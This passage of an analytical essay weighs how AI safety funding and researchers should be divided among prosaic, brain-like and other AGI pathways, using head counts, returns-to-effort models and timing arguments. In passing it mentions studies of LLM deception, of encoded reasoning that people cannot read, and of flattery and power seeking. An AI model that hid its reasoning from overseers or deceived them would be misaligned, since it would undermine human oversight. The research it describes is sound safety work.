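AE Studio funds alignment research from its consulting profits and looks for overlooked ideas. It argues that if the most popular agendas are stuck on mediocre solutions, a varied set of unpopular ones is more likely to lead to something better. One of its ideas is to reverse-engineer how the brain produces empathy and other prosocial behaviour. But AE Studio says AGI is unlikely to mimic the human brain, and it tests such ideas on LLMs and simpler reinforcement learning agents. In one project, researchers train a model so that its internal activity looks similar when it reasons about itself and about others, hoping to make it less deceptive. A planner who sorted research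 by its inspiration would count this project as brain-like, although the systems it is meant to make safer are mostly prosaic.

Funders also reveal their assumptions when they invite proposals. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of the areas concerned LLMs, though one was for ambitious new ideas for aligning superintelligence, which could have included work on other designs. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, whose results may not depend on any one design. Both calls are more than a year old, so a planner should check each funder's current priorities before treating a topic as neglected.

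### The dispute over Coefficient Giving's grants

The online sceptic who thought that AI safety grants served at most one of five or more pathways was criticising Coefficient Giving in particular. Another participant answered by listing its seven most recent grants for AI safety and governance:

- a joint project by METR and RAND on new ways to test AI systems for risky capabilities
- workshops by BlueDot Impact to bring new people into AI safety
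- a governance workshop at a machine learning conference
- general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI
- a University of Maryland study of encoded reasoning in LLMs (reasoning that a model writes in a form people can't read)
- research on misalignment at a laboratory in Cambridge
- work by OpenMined on secure hardware for evaluating LLMs

The participant said these grants paid for training, governance and research on present or near-future models, and that 7 of the 20 most recent had gone to university research.

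Only the Maryland and OpenMined grants are explicitly about LLMs, and secure hardware could protect other software too. The three grants for workshops and governance don't depend on a technical theory of AGI, although the people involved may have one in mind. Even the METR and RAND project could produce methods for testing other systems. The list therefore counts against the claim that the money supports at most one pathway. But the list is short and gives no amounts, so one large grant for LLM research could exceed all the others combined.

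Arb Research's lists of funders support the same conclusion. Coefficient Giving appears under Guaranteed-Safe AI, Scientist AI and the learning-theoretic agenda, so its grants cover more than the sceptic allowed. But it doesn't appear under brain-like AGI safety, which deals with the category of AGI that Byrnes considers most likely.

The other participant also asked how the basic science the sceptic preferred would help if present models were so different from AGI, since much of the science of AI consists of studying present models. The sceptic answered that, until the right theory is known, searching for it and reducing the risk are the same work. This may be true of the search for a theory, but it doesn't apply to a training course or to research on how governments should respond to AI, which people can use under more than one theory.

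### An earlier attempt to map the field

In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) asked whether safety researchers were covering the right combinations of problems and paradigms. They pointed out that people often analyse a safety problem under one paradigm, for example by asking whether an operator can safely interrupt a reinforcement learning agent.

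"AI Paradigms and AI Safety" distinguishes two kinds of paradigm: artefacts, which are types of AI system, and techniques, which are the methods used to build them. The distinction is useful for counting because one technique can produce several artefacts that need different safety work. The paper examines how safety research was distributed across both kinds, using research and media documents from AI Topics, an official publication of the AAAI. It concludes that the research was heavily weighted towards certain paradigms and did too little to anticipate future ones.

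Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommended that safety researchers state which artefacts and techniques each problem applies to. If authors did this routinely, a planner could classify their work without guessing. The study's distribution is now only of historical interest, because LLMs have since come to dominate the field. It also counts documents, which is a poor substitute for counting people.

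### Errors in counting

Counting papers instead of people would make prosaic safety look much smaller than it is. Arb Research lists 18 publications under its two entries for iterative alignment, during and after the first stage of training, and 6 under brain-like AGI safety. That ratio is 3 to 1, while the ratio of estimated staff is at least 100 to 1. Company teams can spend most of their time on models they release without writing a paper about every change, whereas an independent researcher may publish nearly all of their work as posts.

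**Treating product safety as AGI safety** has the opposite effect. The iterative alignment entry includes post-training teams at most AI companies, which is why Arb Research says "over 500" only "in some sense". Many of these people make chatbots follow instructions or avoid giving dangerous medical advice, which customers would want even if nobody expected AGI. Suppose only a fifth of 500 FTEs goes to problems that would matter for AGI. The prosaic count for this agenda would then be 100, and its ratio to the upper estimate for brain-like AGI safety would fall from 100:1 to 20:1.

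Leaving out product teams completely would also be wrong, because some of their methods may help make prosaic AGI safe. A planner could ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway. If it would, the work still counts as existing effort, but a charitable funder has little reason to pay for more of it.

**Unpublished company work** is harder to correct for. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, and noted that much of the company's public safety work now appears in the long system cards published with its models. Most unpublished safety work is probably on LLMs, because companies sell them, so the prosaic count may be too low. But missing the same number of people would distort the count for a small pathway much more. If a company had ten people secretly studying the safety of a brain-like design, including them would raise that pathway's estimate from 1–5 to 11–15,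 while ten more people on iterative alignment would raise that estimate by at most 2%.

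## Computing an allocation and seeing when the probabilities matter

To work out how many people each pathway should have, a planner needs weights, carry-over scores, a rough head count and an estimate of how much good the hundredth researcher on a pathway does compared with the first. She can then also calculate how much she would lose by using the wrong weights, which is the most direct test of Byrnes's claim that the weights hardly matter.

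### Why extra researchers add less and less

Cotton-Barratt (2015) faced a similar problem in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He wanted to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives later, without knowing how hard either problem was. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total effort spent on it, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to that chance.

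In another essay, Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from uncertainty about how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem takes a certain number of researcher-years to solve, and nobody knows that number even to the nearest power of ten. To use invented figures, a planner might think it lies between 10 and 10,000, with the probability spread evenly over the three factors of ten. The first 100 researcher-years then give her a one-in-three chance of success, the next 900 add another third, and the next 9,000 add the last third. Within that range, each doubling of researcher-years adds about 10 percentage points.

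After z researcher-years, the chance of success in this example is ln(z/10) ÷ ln(1,000), where ln is the natural logarithm. One more researcher-year adds about 1/(6.9z), which is 0.14 percentage points when z is 100 and 0.014 points when z is 1,000. If the problem is still unsolved after 100 researcher-years, the planner can rule out the easiest possibilities, so the next researcher-year adds a little more, about 0.22 points. If it is still unsolved after 1,000, the next researcher-year adds far less, about 0.04 points.

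Making a pathway safe involves many problems, but Cotton-Barratt argues that a field of many dissimilar problems also has roughly logarithmic returns, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. He cites drug approvals in the United States, which have accumulated at a steady rate while spending has grown exponentially, though he admits this pattern may have other causes.

The shape of the returns curve depends on what opportunities exist. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* links logarithmic returns to an inverse-square distribution, in which a funder who accepts projects half as cost-effective can spend twice as much in total. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields. Their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square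 root in new fields, where returns diminish more slowly. Brain-like AGI safety, with one to five people, is a new field.

### The best division of a budget

The planner can now write down the value of an allocation by adding up one term for each pathway:

value = sum of (weight × stakes × ln of effort)

The stakes of a pathway are how much better things would go if researchers solved its safety problem, given that it is the one that leads to AGI. For now, we assume that no work carries over between pathways and that doubling effort helps equally on all of them.

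One more researcher on a pathway adds value equal to the pathway's weight × stakes ÷ effort. If this value is higher for brain-like AGI than for prosaic AGI, the planner can do better by moving someone from prosaic to brain-like work. The allocation is best when one more researcher would add the same value on every pathway, which happens when each pathway's effort is proportional to its weight times its stakes.

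Suppose, using invented numbers, that prosaic AGI has a probability of 60%, brain-like AGI 30% and other designs 10%. If the stakes are equal, a field of 100 people should assign 60, 30 and 10 people to them. If the stakes for brain-like AGI were twice as high, probability times stakes would be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the best shares would be about 46%, 46% and 8%. Misjudging a pathway's stakes by a factor of two distorts the plan as much as misjudging its probability by a factor of two. Someone who agrees with Byrnes about how dangerous brain-like AGI would be has to consider how stakes affect the allocation, even if she never changes her probabilities.

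Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, made a similar recommendation without a formula. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions about future AI. By this standard she found MIRI's controversial work quite useful, because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. She also listed assumptions that few people were exploring, such as an AGI built from many separately trained parts. The formula favors neglected assumptions because it divides by effort, so the first people to work on one do the most good. But her advice doesn't specify how many people should work on each part of the space, or whether an assumption with a 1% probability is reasonable enough to include.

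With diminishing returns, the planner gets a higher expected value by spreading her budget. People often defend this kind of spread by comparing it to an investor's portfolio. One critic replied on an online forum that investors accept a lower expected return when they diversify to reduce variance, whereas safety researchers should want the largest expected reduction in risk. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but the planner's reason for spreading her budget doesn't depend on reducing variance.

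### What wrong weights cost

Suppose the planner's budget shares don't match the true weights. When the stakes are equal, she can measure the damage by dividing each pathway's true weight by its budget share, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results, weighting each pathway by its true weight. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which information theorists use to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another.

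If the pathways' true weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss in value from an equal split is 0.6 × ln(1.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.3), or about 0.20. Because value also depends on the logarithm of the budget, this loss is equivalent to cutting the budget by about 18% (multiplying it by e^(−0.20), or 0.82). The table gives the losses from some other splits.

| Prosaic | Brain-like | Other | Equivalent loss of budget |
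|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 2% |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 19% |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 62% |

A planner who is wrong by 10 percentage points about prosaic AGI and 5 about each of the others loses almost nothing. If she confuses 30% with 60% for brain-like AGI, the loss is 19%. A field with $100 million to spend should be willing to pay something for better probability estimates to avoid a loss that large. Still, 19% is much less than the loss from putting 98% of the budget into the pathway that is in fact most likely.

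The last division loses value because it gives brain-like AGI 1% of the effort when it should get 30%, a thirtyfold cut. The extra 38 percentage points for prosaic AGI make up for less than a third of the resulting loss. Rough weights are therefore good enough as long as no category gets far less than its weight. This supports Byrnes's advice to work on all three categories and most of his claim about the probabilities, but it doesn't support the view that any division will do once somebody is working on each category.

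Taken literally, the formula implies an infinite loss from giving a pathway no resources, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is an artefact, since a chance of success can't fall below zero, and in the earlier example the first 10 researcher-years achieved nothing.

An equal split becomes riskier as the number of categories grows. In the worst case, one pathway was certain all along, and an equal split among n categories has a loss of ln n. That wastes two-thirds of the budget with three categories and 99% with the 100 pathways that the online sceptic suggested. If the planner divided "other" into eight equally likely designs and gave each of the ten resulting categories the same amount, her loss would rise from 18% to 70%, although her beliefs about AGI would not have changed.

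Dividing the budget by weight avoids this problem. The eight designs would still get 10% between them, and prosaic AGI would keep its 60%. The sceptic's objection therefore applies most strongly to a planner who refuses to assign probabilities, because her list of categories then determines the plan.

Carry-over between pathways can reverse the ranking in the table. Suppose the six judgements about carry-over in the earlier table are right, for example that 30% of prosaic safety work is useful for brain-like AGI. With the same true weights, the best division is about 68% prosaic, 32% brain-like and nothing specifically for "other", which benefits from work on the first two. An equal split then costs 19% of the budget, but the 98–1–1 division costs only 5%. Whether the field's present concentration on LLMs is a serious mistake depends more on carry-over than on small differences in the weights.

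### Where the next researcher should go

Most planners can only decide where to add one person to the existing field, so they need to account for how crowded each pathway is. In his comparison of early and late AI, Cotton-Barratt used his colleagues' median estimates. They thought early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as late AI, but that researchers in 2015 knew better what would be useful for it, a factor of 1.5. They also expected it to receive a tenth of the total effort. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early AI did about three times as much direct good, even though early AI was much less likely.

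The same reasoning gives a break-even weight, the probability of brain-like AGI above which the next researcher does more good there than on prosaic AGI. Suppose 500 people work on prosaic AGI safety and 3 on brain-like AGI safety, in line with the earlier head count, and that these are the only two pathways, with equal stakes. If t is the carry-over from prosaic to brain-like work, and nothing carries over in the other direction, brain-like AGI safety has the equivalent of 3 + 500t researchers.

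If b is the probability of brain-like AGI and p the probability of prosaic AGI, another brain-like researcher is worth b ÷ (3 + 500t). Another prosaic researcher is worth p ÷ 500, plus t times what the brain-like researcher is worth. The two are equal when the odds of brain-like AGI, b ÷ p, are

(3 + 500t) ÷ (500(1 − t))

Since b and p add up to 1, this simplifies to b = (3 + 500t) ÷ 503. The break-even weight is therefore the fraction of all 503 people's work that would be useful for brain-like AGI. So few people work directly on brain-like AGI that this fraction is almost the same as t.

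The calculation so far assumes that both problems are equally tractable, meaning each doubling of effort does as much for one as for the other. If a doubling does only a tenth as much for brain-like AGI, the odds needed to break even are ten times as high. The table shows how quickly lower tractability raises the break-even weight.

| Carry-over t | Equal tractability | Half | A tenth | A hundredth |
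|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 19% | 54% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 47% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

Cotton-Barratt left tractability out of his simple model because he didn't expect it to differ much between problems of very uncertain difficulty. If a planner's estimates of difficulty covered six powers of ten for one problem and three for the other, doubling effort would help half as much with the first. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* allows for larger differences, also assuming logarithmic returns. The last column is therefore an extreme case, in which prosaic safety is about as tractable as problems get and brain-like safety is about as intractable as they get.

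With equal tractability and no carry-over, the weights hardly affect where the next researcher should go. Anyone who gives brain-like AGI a weight above 0.6% should assign that person to it, so planners at 5% and 95% would agree. Byrnes's position is therefore fairly consistent, since he sees hardly any overlap between LLM safety and brain-like AGI safety. At a carry-over of 0.3, planners at 20% and 40% should make opposite choices. Someone who shares Greenblatt's expectation that many methods will transfer, and puts the carry-over at 0.6, would need a weight above 60% to add anyone to brain-like AGI safety.

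Errors in the head count matter mainly when carry-over is low. Counting reinforcement learning safety as brain-like raises the head count from 3 to 79. The break-even weight then rises from 0.6% to about 14% at zero carry-over, but only from 30% to 40% at a carry-over of 0.3.

The advantage of a neglected pathway also shrinks as people join it. If prosaic work stays at 500 researchers, a planner who gives brain-like AGI 30% and expects no carry-over should keep adding researchers to it until it has about 214. With a carry-over of 0.1 she should stop at about 143, and with 0.3 she has no reason to add any.

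A funder who adds a moderate amount to a lopsided field can often ignore large disagreements about the weights. Suppose 588 people work on prosaic AGI and 6 on each of the other two categories, with no carry-over, and a funder can pay for 60 more. With weights of 60% prosaic, 30% brain-like and 10% other, the funder should add 48 people to brain-like AGI, 12 to "other" and none to prosaic AGI. Swapping the prosaic and brain-like weights changes the split to about 56 and 4, still with nobody added to prosaic AGI.

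These calculations count 500 prosaic researchers with a carry-over of 0.3 as 150 people working on brain-like AGI safety. This is a problem because those 150 would all be doing the work that happens to transfer, such as isolating computers or probing networks, and none would be looking for a reward function that makes a brain-like AGI care about people.

Suppose instead that brain-like safety has two equally valuable parts, and that prosaic work has a carry-over score of 0.6 for the first and 0 for the second, so the average is still 0.3. If the three existing specialists all work on the second part and the next person joins them, the break-even weight falls from 30% to about 1.2%. With the same change, the 98–1–1 division would lose much more than 5%. A planner therefore learns more by asking which problems nobody else's work will solve than by refining an average carry-over score.

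### What it would be worth to know the pathway

Researchers could also try to find out which pathway will lead to AGI. By Christiano's upper bound, knowing this in advance would speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely pathway. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, that is a factor of at most 1.67.

A commenter asked whether he should have used the least likely possibility instead, and imagined a field that divides its effort in proportion to the weights. If the correct pathway had a probability of 10%, only a tenth of the field's work would be useful, and knowing the pathway in advance would have let the field do ten times as much useful work.

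Christiano replied that he was thinking of the first unit of effort, which a researcher would devote to the most likely pathway. That effort has a 60% chance of being useful, and knowing the pathway would raise the chance to 100%. He agreed that an unlucky researcher could have much less impact than they would have had with the right information. The commenter accepted this for one person, but pointed out that a group would work on several pathways to reduce its risk.

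Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. In the commenter's version, knowing the pathway speeds the field up by a factor of 1.67 if the truth is prosaic AGI, 3.33 if it is brain-like AGI, and 10 if it is something else. The average is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. Other probabilities would give the same average, because each pathway's speed-up is 1 divided by its probability, so each term in the sum equals 1. The average speed-up in a proportionally divided field therefore always equals the number of categories, which depends on how finely the planner divides the possibilities.

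Averaging speed-ups also exaggerates the benefit. Cotton-Barratt warns in a footnote that a planner should compare expected values rather than take the expected value of a ratio. On average, 46% of the divided field's work is useful (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), so perfect knowledge would multiply the useful work by about 2.2. With logarithmic returns, the gain equals that from multiplying the budget by about 2.5.

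Knowing the actual pathway would help the planner much more than getting the probabilities right, because even perfectly accurate probabilities leave most of the uncertainty in place. Moving from an equal split to the best division for probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% is worth the same as increasing the budget by 22%, while knowing the actual pathway would be worth an increase of about 145%. A research programme on the future of AI would therefore be worth far more if it could rule out a pathway than if it only changed a pathway's probability from 40% to 50%.

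### Changing the assumptions

Cotton-Barratt cautioned that his models relied quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions. The calculations above also rely on it, and some changes to the assumptions make the weights much more important.

In a small field, one such change is a minimum team size. A researcher who works alone has nobody to check their ideas, and some projects achieve nothing below a certain scale. One online commenter noted that spending $2 million instead of $1 million would not have given anyone much chance of developing a Covid vaccine and distributing it to billions of people. The earlier example already includes a minimum, since the problem can't be solved with fewer than 10 researcher-years.

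If the field has only 30 researcher-years and splits them equally among three such problems, it has no chance of solving any of them. Splitting them proportionally, into 18, 9 and 3, gives a 5% chance of being prepared for the pathway that AGI takes, and putting all 30 into prosaic AGI gives nearly 10%. With 3,000 researcher-years, putting them all into prosaic AGI is the worst of the three choices, giving 50%, compared with 67% for an equal split and 70% for a proportional one. The weights matter more to a small field because the planner has to choose which pathway to abandon. For brain-like AGI safety, a minimum team size could also mean that one more researcher achieves little alone, so a funder would have to support either a whole group or nobody.

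The weights also matter more if returns diminish slowly. With linear returns, the five-hundredth researcher does as much good as the first, so the planner should put everything into the pathway with the highest product of weight and stakes. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, an equal split would waste 44% of the budget and even a proportional split would waste 23%. A shift in one pathway's weight from 51% to 49% could move every researcher to another pathway, although choosing wrongly in such a close case would do little harm.

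Square-root returns, which Wagner-Döbler found in new fields, lie between these cases. The best shares are then proportional to the squares of the weights, or about 78%, 20% and 2%, and an equal split wastes 28% of the budget instead of 18%. So if all safety research is still new enough to have square-root returns, planners should set the weights more carefully and concentrate more on the leading pathway.

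A researcher can't divide a career according to these percentages. The right choice is the pathway where one more person adds most, and the weights matter only if they could move the researcher across the break-even point. They almost never do at zero carry-over, but they often will at 0.3, and then they matter more for a career than for a field because crossing that point redirects all of a person's work. Skill also shifts the break-even point, especially when carry-over is high. For someone who is three times as productive on LLMs as on neuroscience, the break-even weight at zero carry-over rises only from 0.6% to 1.8%. At a carry-over of 0.3 it rises from 30% to about 90%, because this person's LLM work would do nine-tenths as much for brain-like AGI safety as working on it directly.

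The calculations also assume a single planner whose decisions nobody else reacts to. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* makes a similar simplification, with one funder controlling all of the community's money for reducing AI risk. Suppose instead that two funders each control half of the budget and take each other's spending into account. The first gives prosaic AGI a weight of 60%, brain-like AGI 30% and other pathways 10%, and the second swaps the first two weights. The first then puts about 92% of its money into prosaic AGI, and the second puts about 92% into brain-like AGI. Each funder's weights determine nearly all of its spending, even though the field as a whole has a reasonable division of 46%, 46% and 8%.

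Safety work might also have no chance of succeeding on one of the pathways. Its tractability there would be zero, and the planner should spend nothing on it however likely that pathway is. The weights of the other pathways would still determine how to divide the money between them. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* discusses teleportation as a problem outside the usual range. One more teleportation researcher could study a field of physics that might lead to a suitable theory, but this indirect route would be unlikely to work.

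When Christiano wrote his essay, some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. He answered that nobody could be confident about this, because proving that a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible approach. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be very valuable, because people would then know they couldn't catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI and would have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe.

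A planner who is unsure whether a pathway's safety problem can be solved can multiply the pathway's weight by the probability that it can, then rescale the weights to sum to 100%. If she gives prosaic AGI a weight of 60% and the other two pathways 30% and 10%, and discounts only prosaic alignment, a 50% chance that it is feasible changes the shares to about 43%, 43% and 14%. A 10% chance changes them to about 13%, 65% and 22%. Either change is larger than most planners would make after another year of debating which kind of AGI will come first.

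Working on the problem doesn't quickly show whether it can be solved. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu analyses how someone should divide limited effort among approaches of unknown quality. A failure could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, and Wu finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. Byrnes's slow year of applying neuroscience to alignment could similarly be a reason to try different approaches to brain-like AGI safety, or a reason to lower the estimate of its tractability and assign the next researcher elsewhere.

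## Correcting for when each pathway arrives and in what order

Two pathways with the same weight don't necessarily deserve the same effort, because one may arrive decades before the other. Researchers have to finish their safety work before the system exists, and if a pathway arrives late, other people will have many more years to do that work.

### How much more an early arrival counts

Christiano guessed in 2016 that an hour of alignment work was perhaps 10 times more important if AI came within the next 15 years (by 2031) than if it came later. He reasoned that alignment work has diminishing returns. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on alignment, so one more hour adds more than it would after decades of work.

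Growth in the field could produce a factor of this size. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by 20% a year. At that rate, ignoring work already done, researchers will have put in about 10 times as much effort after 22 years as after 10. With logarithmic returns, an hour today is worth about 10 times as much if AGI arrives in 10 years as if it arrives in 22. If the field stopped growing, the factor would be only 2.2.

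Suppose a planner gives two pathways 50% each, and the early one has a factor of 10 and the late one a factor of 1. Multiplying weight by factor gives 5 and 0.5, so the early pathway should get about 91% of the effort and the late one 9%. Splitting the effort evenly would be equivalent to losing 32% of the budget. In the earlier example, confusing a weight of 30% with one of 60% was equivalent to losing only 19%, so a planner can lose more by ignoring dates than by getting a probability badly wrong.

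Most pathways could arrive either early or late, which makes the correction smaller. In the invented table of weights by date, prosaic and brain-like AGI each have an overall weight of 40%. If a planner applies the factor of 10 to arrivals by 2039, prosaic AGI gets about 68% of the effort and brain-like AGI 23%.

A planner who has already divided by the total effort she expects on each pathway would count the same advantage twice if she also multiplied by an urgency factor. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, for example, expected early AI to receive a tenth of the total effort, which is another way of getting a factor of 10.

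The factor also assumes that more researchers will join later. Suppose a planner has 100 researcher-years and gives the early and late pathways equal weight. If later researchers will add 900 researcher-years to the late pathway and none to the early one, she should put all 100 into the early one. If they will add none to either, she should split hers evenly. Only one to five people work on brain-like AGI safety, so she can't assume a large future workforce.

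### Byrnes's exception and his reasons for starting early

Byrnes advised preparing for all three categories unless prosaic AGI is only about five years away, which he considered unlikely. In the 2024 version of *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, he was annoyed that many people saw LLMs reaching AGI within a couple of years as the only reason for alarm, since a different kind of AGI that killed everyone in 2045 would be just as bad.

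His exception requires near certainty about the date. Suppose either prosaic AGI arrives within five years, with a factor of 10, or brain-like AGI arrives much later, with a factor of 1. If the planner gives the early arrival a 90% chance, brain-like AGI should get about 1% of the effort. Its share rises to about 9% if that chance is 50%, and to about 29% if it is 20%. So a planner who thinks early prosaic AGI is unlikely should still put most of her effort into it, but she has no reason to drop the later pathway.

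The urgency factor leaves out two reasons Byrnes gives for starting early on later pathways. First, nobody knows how long the research will take. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If aliens announced that they would arrive in 50 years and transform the world, people would not wait to prepare just because 50 years is a long time. Second, he thinks it would be better to know even a vague solution 10 years before AGI than to find one just in time, and better still to know it 20 years before.

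His second reason is that people are slow to agree. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win wide acceptance, while scientists refined the arguments, gathered evidence and wrote textbooks. If researchers showed that a particular design was too dangerous, people who had built careers on it would probably not switch to another at once. A safe alternative would help only if AGI developers used it, and a funder can't make them agree quickly by spending more at the last moment.

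A pathway that looks late may also arrive sooner than expected. Byrnes points out that LLMs went from not existing to attracting enormous investment within several years. He thinks a neglected approach could do the same, and that brain-like AGI is possible in the 2030s, even as early as 2030.

### The case for waiting

The online sceptic who criticised Coefficient Giving's grants drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The sceptic argued that if researchers understand in 5, 10 or 15 years how AGI will work, a $1 million grant might then produce more useful knowledge than the whole fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, would today. Taking a round figure of $10 billion for the fortune, this means that one dollar spent then might produce more useful knowledge than $10,000 spent now.

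Part of that difference could come from trying to spend so much at once, since a small field can't use $10 billion well. The rest must come from knowing the design. By Christiano's upper bound, this speeds up research by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. A 10,000-fold gain would therefore require p to be at most 1 in 10,000. The sceptic, who suggested that there could be a million theories of the mind, might accept this. But a planner who gives even 10% to one design that she could study now can gain at most a factor of 10 from knowing the design.

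Christiano thought that having the AI in front of them might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do. Suppose a safety problem takes between 1 and 30 years to solve, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and researchers learn the design two years before AGI arrives. If they start only then, they have a 20% chance of finishing in time. If they start 10 years earlier, they have a 73% chance, provided their early work fits the design.

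Now suppose that knowing the design makes everyone six times as fast. The researchers who waited have a 73% chance, and those who started early have 91%, because they get the speed-up too. The advantage of starting early shrinks from 53 percentage points to 18. Waiting might make sense if the money could do more good elsewhere in the meantime.

Waiting makes most sense for "other" designs that nobody can describe yet, and a funder can save money for them in the meantime. She has less to gain by waiting on prosaic AGI, since Christiano thought in 2016 that people could already study its alignment almost as well as if it existed. Brain-like AGI falls in between. Byrnes agrees that some of the work will have to wait for the details, but a funder can't save up trained researchers the way she can save money. A field of three people that doubled every year would take five years to reach about 100.

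### When one kind of AI builds the next

Pathways can also arrive one after another. LLMs might become good enough at AI research to invent brain-like AGI, or to help people invent it, whether or not anyone calls the LLMs themselves AGI. A planner then needs to estimate which pathway will come first, how likely a second is to follow, and how soon.

Suppose brain-like AGI needs 20 more years of research at today's pace. If AI makes that research four times as fast, brain-like AGI will arrive in five years. By then, people will have done 20 years' worth of safety research if AI speeds it up just as much, but only five years' worth if it continues at today's pace. The planner therefore needs to compare how much AI speeds up each kind of research. Some safety work, such as persuading developers, may hardly speed up at all.

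### How far AI has automated AI research

AI companies make most of the measurements themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

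Public benchmarks can't replace such internal figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later, but that improvement doesn't show how much faster anyone is developing new AI.

OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. A chart from OpenAI's report,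 reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Spending indicates how heavily researchers use the agents, but it doesn't measure the benefit they get.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, questioned similar evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

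*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several experts think agents are picking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, agents could lead a growing share of a company's projects without getting much closer to inventing a new kind of AI.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI system to a given capability.

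A gain in efficiency affects later gains in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration in efficiency sustains itself if

direct effect of efficiency on the pace of improvement + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on the pace of improvement) > 1

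With invented values, the total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so the growth rate would gradually fall. If more capable AI became much more useful for research and the last effect rose from 0.8 to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise. Even full automation might not be enough, because ideas could become harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. From engineers' reported gains, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. Over 10 points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4,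 while a 15% gain multiplies it by about 4.

The self-reported gains range from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to roughly 4 times in an Anthropic document, both cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In a note for METR (2026), two of them described the calibration as "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Faster progress on LLMs also wouldn't necessarily bring brain-like AGI closer. Cunningham and colleagues consider that AI might become very good at optimising some algorithms but not at other kinds of algorithmic improvement. That would speed up the prosaic pathway, but people would still have to invent a new pathway themselves.

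A shortage of computing power might slow LLM research more than brain-like research, if Byrnes is right that one graphics card could train a brain-like AGI. Finding the algorithm would still take more than one card, because researchers have to run many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs.

### How well AI does alignment research

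The best evidence on automated safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). A team from Anthropic and elsewhere built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, such as deception, flattery and power seeking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small LLM for about 30 minutes, and shared the results.

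The leading method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On the seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

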